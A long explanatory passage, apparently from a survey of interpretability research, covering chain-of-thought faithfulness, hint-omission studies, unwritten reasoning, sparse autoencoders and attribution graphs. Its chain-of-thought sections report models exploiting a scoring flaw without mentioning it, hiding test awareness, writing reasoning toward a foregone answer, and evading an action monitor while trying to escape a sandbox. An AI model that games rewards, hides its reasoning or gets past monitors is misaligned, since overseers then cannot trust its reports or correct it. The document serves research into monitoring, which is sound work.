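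Accounts this good are still rare. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Chain of thought, the explanation people use most

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, rather than examine its circuits. Developers also rely on this text, often by having a second model check it for signs of trouble.

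Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why models write so much down. A single pass through a network allows only as many sequential steps as its layers can provide. If a calculation needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back, and continue from there on the next pass, as a person does with pencil and paper.

This makes a chain of thought more likely to be faithful than the reply about carrying, which came after the number 95 and could not have influenced it. The answer to a long problem may depend on every line written before it, but it does not always. A model can compute an answer inside its layers and then write reasoning that leads there. Anthropic describes the worry as a model "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

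Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it had no evident means of computing, and added that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The problem's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when the true value is about 0.755. Tracing the model's computation showed that it got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. It had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine, although its written reasoning presented the cosine as a step toward the answer.

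They checked this in two ways. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer made the chain of thought end at the new suggestion. On a similar problem that only required the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever the user suggested. Its written reasoning was faithful only when it could do the calculation, but its style was equally confident in both cases.

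Lindsey and colleagues chose an artificial example and already suspected what they would find. Tracing every chain of thought this way would be impractical, so other researchers have looked for a test that uses only the text.

### How often models mention a hint they used

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic devised such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions in four steps:

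1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

The researchers used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, while others were improper to use, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers also corrected the results for changes of answer that would have happened by chance.

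Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The averages for improper hints were lower, at 20% and 29%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Both models mentioned the hint less often on hard science questions than on easier general ones, by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 in relative terms. This is a bad sign for reading chains of thought to understand how a model solves problems that people find difficult.

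In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of their chains of thought mentioned the flaw.

The test measures only whether the chain of thought mentions one known influence, the hint, so the 25% does not mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A chain of thought could omit the hint and describe everything else correctly, or mention the hint and be wrong about the rest. But the test does show that a reader cannot assume an influence was absent just because the text doesn't mention it, and an overseer looking for a hidden aim would be relying on that assumption.

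There is also a serious objection to generalising from this result, which is that copying a hinted answer takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when it made the hints complex enough to require reasoning, that reasoning nearly always appeared in the chain of thought. On this view, the chain of thought is fairly reliable only about influences that are hard for the model to act on. Sabotaging a company's software without detection is hard, so a plan to do it should show up there.

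The argument was good for the models of 2025. But its strength depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and that grew quickly in 2026.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by forbidding the chain of thought and seeing how hard a problem the model can still solve. They express difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, which they estimate by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

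chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon had doubled roughly every year. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

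OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed it within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up with the same set of tasks, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The original study had not expected a 30-minute horizon until the end of the decade. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in several task sets, so its success curve hardly falls and has no clear halfway point. To get an estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail every one. Without that assumption, the curve gave a horizon of about two and a half hours, which they did not believe.

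The UK government's AI Security Institute obtained a similar result for mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's tests, Astra could solve problems without written working when those problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long Astra takes to solve them, and Astra might still fail at a different kind of task that takes a person just as long.

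Part of the change seems to come from Astra's design. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the model but made it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is reportedly a form of looping, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Each loop adds steps to the calculation, as a chain of thought does, but the intermediate results remain activations. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

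Looping is not the only cause, and a developer who avoided it would not escape the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also reason better without writing when their base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

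perplexity = exp( −average of log p )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same relationship. A correlation between models does not prove that lower perplexity is itself the cause, since the models differ in other ways. But lower perplexity is also what developers aim for when they train a base model, so they are unlikely to give it up for the sake of readable reasoning.

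A model might also leave the revealing parts out of its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at this and presented the finding as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that such control could improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, or through training on text from other models. In AISI's tests, newer models were also better at omitting specified content when researchers told them to, although they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

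OpenAI calls a model's unwritten reasoning and its control over the written text imperfect proxies for what overseers care about, but it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, likewise reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

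The published evidence on Anthropic's Claude models is more about what they leave unwritten than about how much they can work out without writing it down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about whether someone is grading it, and does not always put this into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an audit of its successor, Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings connected an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure includes cases in which the model also wrote that it was in a test, so it does not measure how much of the awareness was hidden. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

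If the written reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor can still check what a model does. UK AISI tested this by having Mythos 5.2 try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that the model carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes both kinds of monitoring more important.

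None of this shows that models have stopped using their chains of thought. Astra still writes one, and presumably has to for a problem that would take a person a week. But METR's reassurance covered only plans too difficult for a model to form without writing, and these may no longer include plans that would take a person 20 minutes.

### What philosophers mean by an explanation

Researchers who disagree about whether a chain of thought explains an answer sometimes mean different things by "explains". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that people called models interpretable without defining the term and meant several different things by it. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which includes saliency maps and explanations in words. A model can be transparent in three ways: a person can carry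 out its whole calculation in a reasonable time, each of its parts has a meaning, or its learning method comes with guarantees about what it will find.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition meets some of these criteria but not others. Nobody could carry out the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Some of its parts have a meaning, such as the feature for "the sum ends in 5", but to find them, Lindsey and colleagues had to build a more readable substitute for the model. The learning method does not guarantee that the model will add in any particular way. The model's reply about carrying is an excellent post-hoc interpretation if the standard is whether people can follow it.

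Lipton pointed out that post-hoc interpretation may be the only kind people can offer of themselves. Someone who says they recognised a friend by the nose, for example, is not describing how their visual system identified the face. This is a fair defence of post-hoc explanations, but it does not justify the reply about carrying, which describes specific steps that did not happen. Lipton's categories are useful for making people state what they are claiming, but they do not determine which kind of interpretability a particular audience needs.

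The philosopher James Woodward offered a stricter standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argued that explaining something means knowing what would have happened if things had been different, particularly under an intervention. A fall in air pressure explains a storm because changing the pressure would change the weather. A falling barometer helps predict the storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

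By this standard, the reply about carrying explains well why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is wrong about the model's own steps. It correctly answers many questions about different numbers. If the second number had been 53, there would have been nothing to carry and the answer would have been 89, which the model would very probably have given. But the reply also implies that removing the carry inside the model would produce 83, while the two-path account implies 93, and the experiment could decide between them. Much of the confusion over whether models can explain themselves comes from failing to separate how well a model explains the subject matter from how well it explains its own computation.

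Woodward's standard also allows for degrees. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal meets it but answers only one question about what would have changed the result, while an account of the mechanism answers many. The standard alone does not require an account to be short. An enormous table of every possible intervention on a model and its effect would answer every such question, but no person could understand the model just by having the table.

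A researcher also has to name the parts before predicting what will happen when they change. Demichelis compares machine learning to philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine's puzzle, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears, and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. Similarly, if an image classifier is trained only on wolves in snow, its training images don't settle whether "wolf" means the animal or the snow. A researcher naming a feature faces the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues' "6 and 9" feature might stand for an addition, or only for an expectation that the next number will end in 5. The swap to "9 and 9" shows what the feature does in one citation, but the result is compatible with both names. Further interventions can narrow the choice, as further conversation does for the linguist, but they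 never reach the unambiguous translation that Demichelis thinks the word "explainability" implies.

The remaining dispute is whether an explanation has to be true. Rudin objected to explaining opaque models on the grounds that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher replies that the same is true of much good science. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Real molecules do both, but the law still helps people understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure, because the molecules' size and attraction make little difference to that relationship. A simplified explanation of a neural network could give understanding in the same way.

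The philosopher Emily Sullivan accepts that falsehood alone does not discredit an explanation, but wants a way to tell useful idealisations from deceptive ones. Her *SIDEs* (2024) proposes judging explanation methods as scientists judge their idealisations, by what a distortion is for and whether it serves that purpose. Leading feature-attribution methods and counterfactual explanations did not pass this test. Chemists know roughly under what conditions the ideal gas law will break down, but users of SHAP seldom have comparable knowledge of when its explanations will fail.

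Both accounts of the addition are simplified and partly false, so the case is a good test of this view. The two-path account leaves out most of the active features and reduces a gradual estimate to "near 92", but as far as the experiments have gone, it preserves the relationships that produce the answer. The carrying account replaces those relationships with a false one, so it is a poor idealisation of the model, even if it might help a child learn addition. The two-path account is also weak by Sullivan's standard, because no one has mapped where it stops working, as chemists have for the gas law.

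In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argued that people often need to know less about the mechanism than they think. On this view, the limit on their understanding of the world is weak evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, not the model's opacity. Anyone can check Claude's sums with a calculator, and a doctor could learn about a disease from an opaque classifier if independent studies supported the pattern it had found. This is a strong argument about learning from a model's outputs, but it is much less help to an overseer, who is trying to understand the model itself and has no independent study of its aims to compare it with.

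Fleisher's defence of simplification could also apply to a chain of thought, which may leave out a great deal and still convey what mattered, much as the gas law can ignore the size of the molecules. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, most of the chains of thought left out the hint, the one thing known to have changed the answer, as if the gas law had left out pressure.

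## Reverse-engineering a network into features and circuits

Researchers understand one small network almost completely, and it also does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. The hours run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the researchers gave the network the answers to 30% of them during training.

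### Addition by rotation

The network learned to treat numbers as angles, which nobody had told it to do. It works in three steps:

1. The first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. Attention and the neurons combine the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
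3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. But with a single value of k, some wrong answers come very close. If k is 14, an answer 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a full turn and scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would get 5 and the answer 8 too high would get about 1.4.

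Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the first weights, and the later parts of the network used five of those. When the researchers checked the other steps, they found that the sums in step 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in what the output weights read from the neurons, and that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

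Interventions confirmed the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. Blocking the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

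Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could see something that tests of the network's answers had missed. The network soon answered all its training examples correctly, but it failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it improved abruptly. The rotation algorithm had been growing inside the network since about pass 1,400, but the test score jumped only when the network lost the answers it had memorised. This matters to an overseer because it shows that a capability can form well before a test detects it. However, the researchers could measure the algorithm's growth only because they had already worked out its finished form, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

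The analysis took a lot of manual work for a network with one task, and it doesn't establish how every network does that task. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the network's size and the number of hours on the clock, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

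### Superposition: more features than neurons

Most neurons in the clock network deal with one frequency. In a large language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to understand one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

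Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features that are active, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. In symbols, where x is the list of features and the columns of W are the directions,

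h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the constant b is zero in this example. The results depend on how many features are active at once:

| Active features | Stored numbers | What the network reads back |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | A = 0.5, B = 0.5, C = 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | A = 0, B = 0, C = 0 |

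The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one active, but recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement works well if features are rarely active. If each is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on about three inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs, and the network would do better to store two features properly and drop the third.

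Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two numbers. When the features were often active, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposing pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of network with equally important features, and some can still go unrepresented, depending on the data and the number of dimensions.

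A longer list of numbers has room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the length of the list. GPT-3's residual stream, with 12,288 numbers per token, could in principle hold many more than 12,288 features. But no single number would stand for any one feature. In the small example, the first stored number is −0.5 whether the active feature is B or C.

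Superposition would explain why the analysis that worked on the clock network did not work on large models. But the direct evidence for it comes from toy networks, and by 2026 researchers were questioning how much of the difficulty of interpreting large models it accounts for.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. It has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which uses those values to rebuild the original activations:

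fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = d₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the model's list of activations, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The lists eᵢ and dᵢ are the feature's encoder and decoder weights, and bᵢ and d₀ are constants. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ large.

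In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. Raising or lowering the activation of features changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying even if it does not lie.

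The reconstructions were incomplete, accounting for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. A more basic problem is that nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare with the autoencoder's.

The penalty can even favour the wrong features. In the earlier example, A and B together produce the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can describe these as A plus B, with a penalty of 2λ, or as a fourth feature that points in exactly that direction, with a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, adding the fourth feature lowers the total penalty, even though the network itself uses only three. Larger autoencoders can also split a concept into narrow pieces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and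 colleagues (2025) used a related method to look for a "say 'during'" feature across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Imperfect features could still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect users with harmful intentions. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, an open model, and tested them on kinds of request that had not appeared in training, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

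The competing method was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each activation and adds up the weighted activations. It takes little computation, and the basic idea is decades old. On the new requests it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. The researchers had expected the combination to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

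Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe given only its reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests than one given the original activations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder detectors and the probe. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and they doubted that related methods such as transcoders would transform the field soon.

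Despite their result, the features may still be meaningful. "Harmful intent" may be a category that people impose on many different things in the model, so even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. The probe also needed labelled examples of what to look for, and an overseer searching for an unknown problem has none. The autoencoder did find one such problem when a feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before training the probe.

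But that advantage may also be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against using autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples exist. They provide less evidence about whether autoencoders help trace how a model reaches an answer, which probes do not do.

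### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives this as the reason for studying circuits. A transcoder helps by approximating a step of the computation instead of a single set of activations. It takes the same input as a layer's neurons and learns to predict their output using a few active features.

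Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to the output of every later layer. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the neurons. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training again balances accuracy against a penalty on active features.

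Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. It shows the active features and how much each contributes to the others and to the output:

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. The method keeps the model's attention patterns fixed, so these contributions add up exactly to the value of "say Austin" before the threshold. The graph also includes "error nodes" for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so a program keeps only those with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

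Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" in one pass, without writing down that Dallas is in Texas. It might have gone through Texas internally or simply memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed two main routes to the answer:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

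The model also had a shortcut that did not rely on working out the state first. The researchers tested whether the Texas step mattered by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

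The last result is the most convincing because the prompt still said Dallas, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The experiment does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the memorised link, because a strong enough intervention can override both. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger interventions when they substituted places that were not US states. They suggest that these places may fit less naturally into the circuit.

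*ADAG* (2026) describes a system that reduces human labelling by grouping the parts of an attribution graph and labelling the groups automatically. For the Dallas question, it found a similar circuit in a different model, the open Llama 3.1 8B, including a group labelled "Dallas Texas". Changing that group's activation left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", so both alternatives look like other state capitals. Many of the other groups hardly affected the answer, including some labelled as being about other states, so a plausible automatic label doesn't show that a group matters.

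### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas graph is one of the successes of a method that gave insight on about a quarter of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues reported several measures of how closely their transcoders match the original models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, small 18-layer model (10 million features) | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku (30 million features) | 21.7% |
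| Same next token when the transcoder replaces the 18-layer model's neurons | 50% of test prompts |
| Rank correlation between a graph's predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect | 0.72 |

The 50% figure excludes easy cases, since the researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The correlation of 0.72 is high enough to suggest experiments but not to replace them. An intervention had similar effects in the transcoder version and the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged in later layers as errors built up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes the same pattern in image classifiers, which performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced the late layers but got worse when transcoders replaced every layer.

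The method fails entirely on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because unusual prompts are the ones an attacker would use.

Treating attention patterns as fixed leaves another gap in the graphs. When asked which of three years was the end of the Second World War, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct answer only after further investigation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025)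 added an account of attention patterns to the graphs. This fills part of the gap, although the resulting attention circuits are often complicated.

The method has spread beyond Anthropic and beyond text. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders and attribution graphs to models that generate images, and finds that influence shifts from the text to the emerging picture during generation. Choosing features with the graphs led to better interventions than a simpler selection method did, but on one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph-based interventions still destroyed a third of the objects whose colour they were meant to correct.

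### Did the model plan its rhyme?

One of the best-known findings from attribution graphs has had mixed results in later tests. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word at that point made the line end with the new word 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model had planned its rhyme, though they found such features in only about half the poems they studied.

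Other groups looked for the same planning in open models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports independently confirming it, but only with cross-layer transcoders. Six standard ways of intervening on the models revealed no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a readable rhyming circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models, but these models began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme as the line was ending. *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) divided the original result into three claims and could confirm only one. It did not find features for the planned word active before the line began, and such early activity is central to the case for planning.

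None of this refutes the finding about Claude, and *Planning or Improvisation?* does not claim that it does. Different models may write verse differently, and a transcoder with fewer features may miss the planned words. But outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment because Claude's weights are private. The claim that language models in general plan their rhymes now looks weaker than it did in 2025.

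### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can match a model's behaviour perfectly without being the only explanation for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

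The researchers tested every possible part of this network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron can be read as OR if "on" means above 0.5, or as AND if "on" means above 1.5. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

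Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, even when they checked by intervening on the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

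These networks are tiny, and reproducing XOR on four kinds of input is an easy test to pass. Far fewer alternative explanations could fit the clock network, because an explanation had to match 113 possible answers for every pair of numbers, the values of the weights, and the effects of removing each frequency. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this. Researchers seldom check a large model's circuits as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues checked theirs.

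Different descriptions of how a model computes something can be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude adds using rough estimates and tables of last digits. Another group found that language models represent numbers partly as waves and may add them by rotation, like the clock network. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, because a fast rotation can supply the last digit and a slow one the approximate size.

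If two circuits predict the same outputs and the same effects of interventions, an engineer can use either. But an overseer who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour has more reason to worry, because removing one circuit that can produce the behaviour may leave another intact.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

Because trained networks are hard to untangle, some researchers have trained networks that are less tangled to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections through which to mix concepts.

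To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model accurate, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing everything outside the circuit preserved performance, but removing the circuit alone badly damaged it.

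One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The complete circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detected any quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, attention copied the second neuron's value from the position the first neuron had marked, and that value determined the closing mark.

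Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The model's task was to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. It estimated the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the model should underestimate the depth of a long list. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model did start closing nested lists with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error they had not yet observed is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram.

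Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits easier to read but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones.

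Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and translating that change across the bridge, made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. They hope to build such sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a whole frontier model.

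*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the basic idea, finding that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. A single weight can still play different roles in different circuits, so people can understand many weights separately without understanding what they do together. For complex behaviour in more capable models, Gao and colleagues expect circuits so large that people would need AI to make sense of them. They also acknowledge that such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

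## Whether single neurons can be read, and how this changes as models grow

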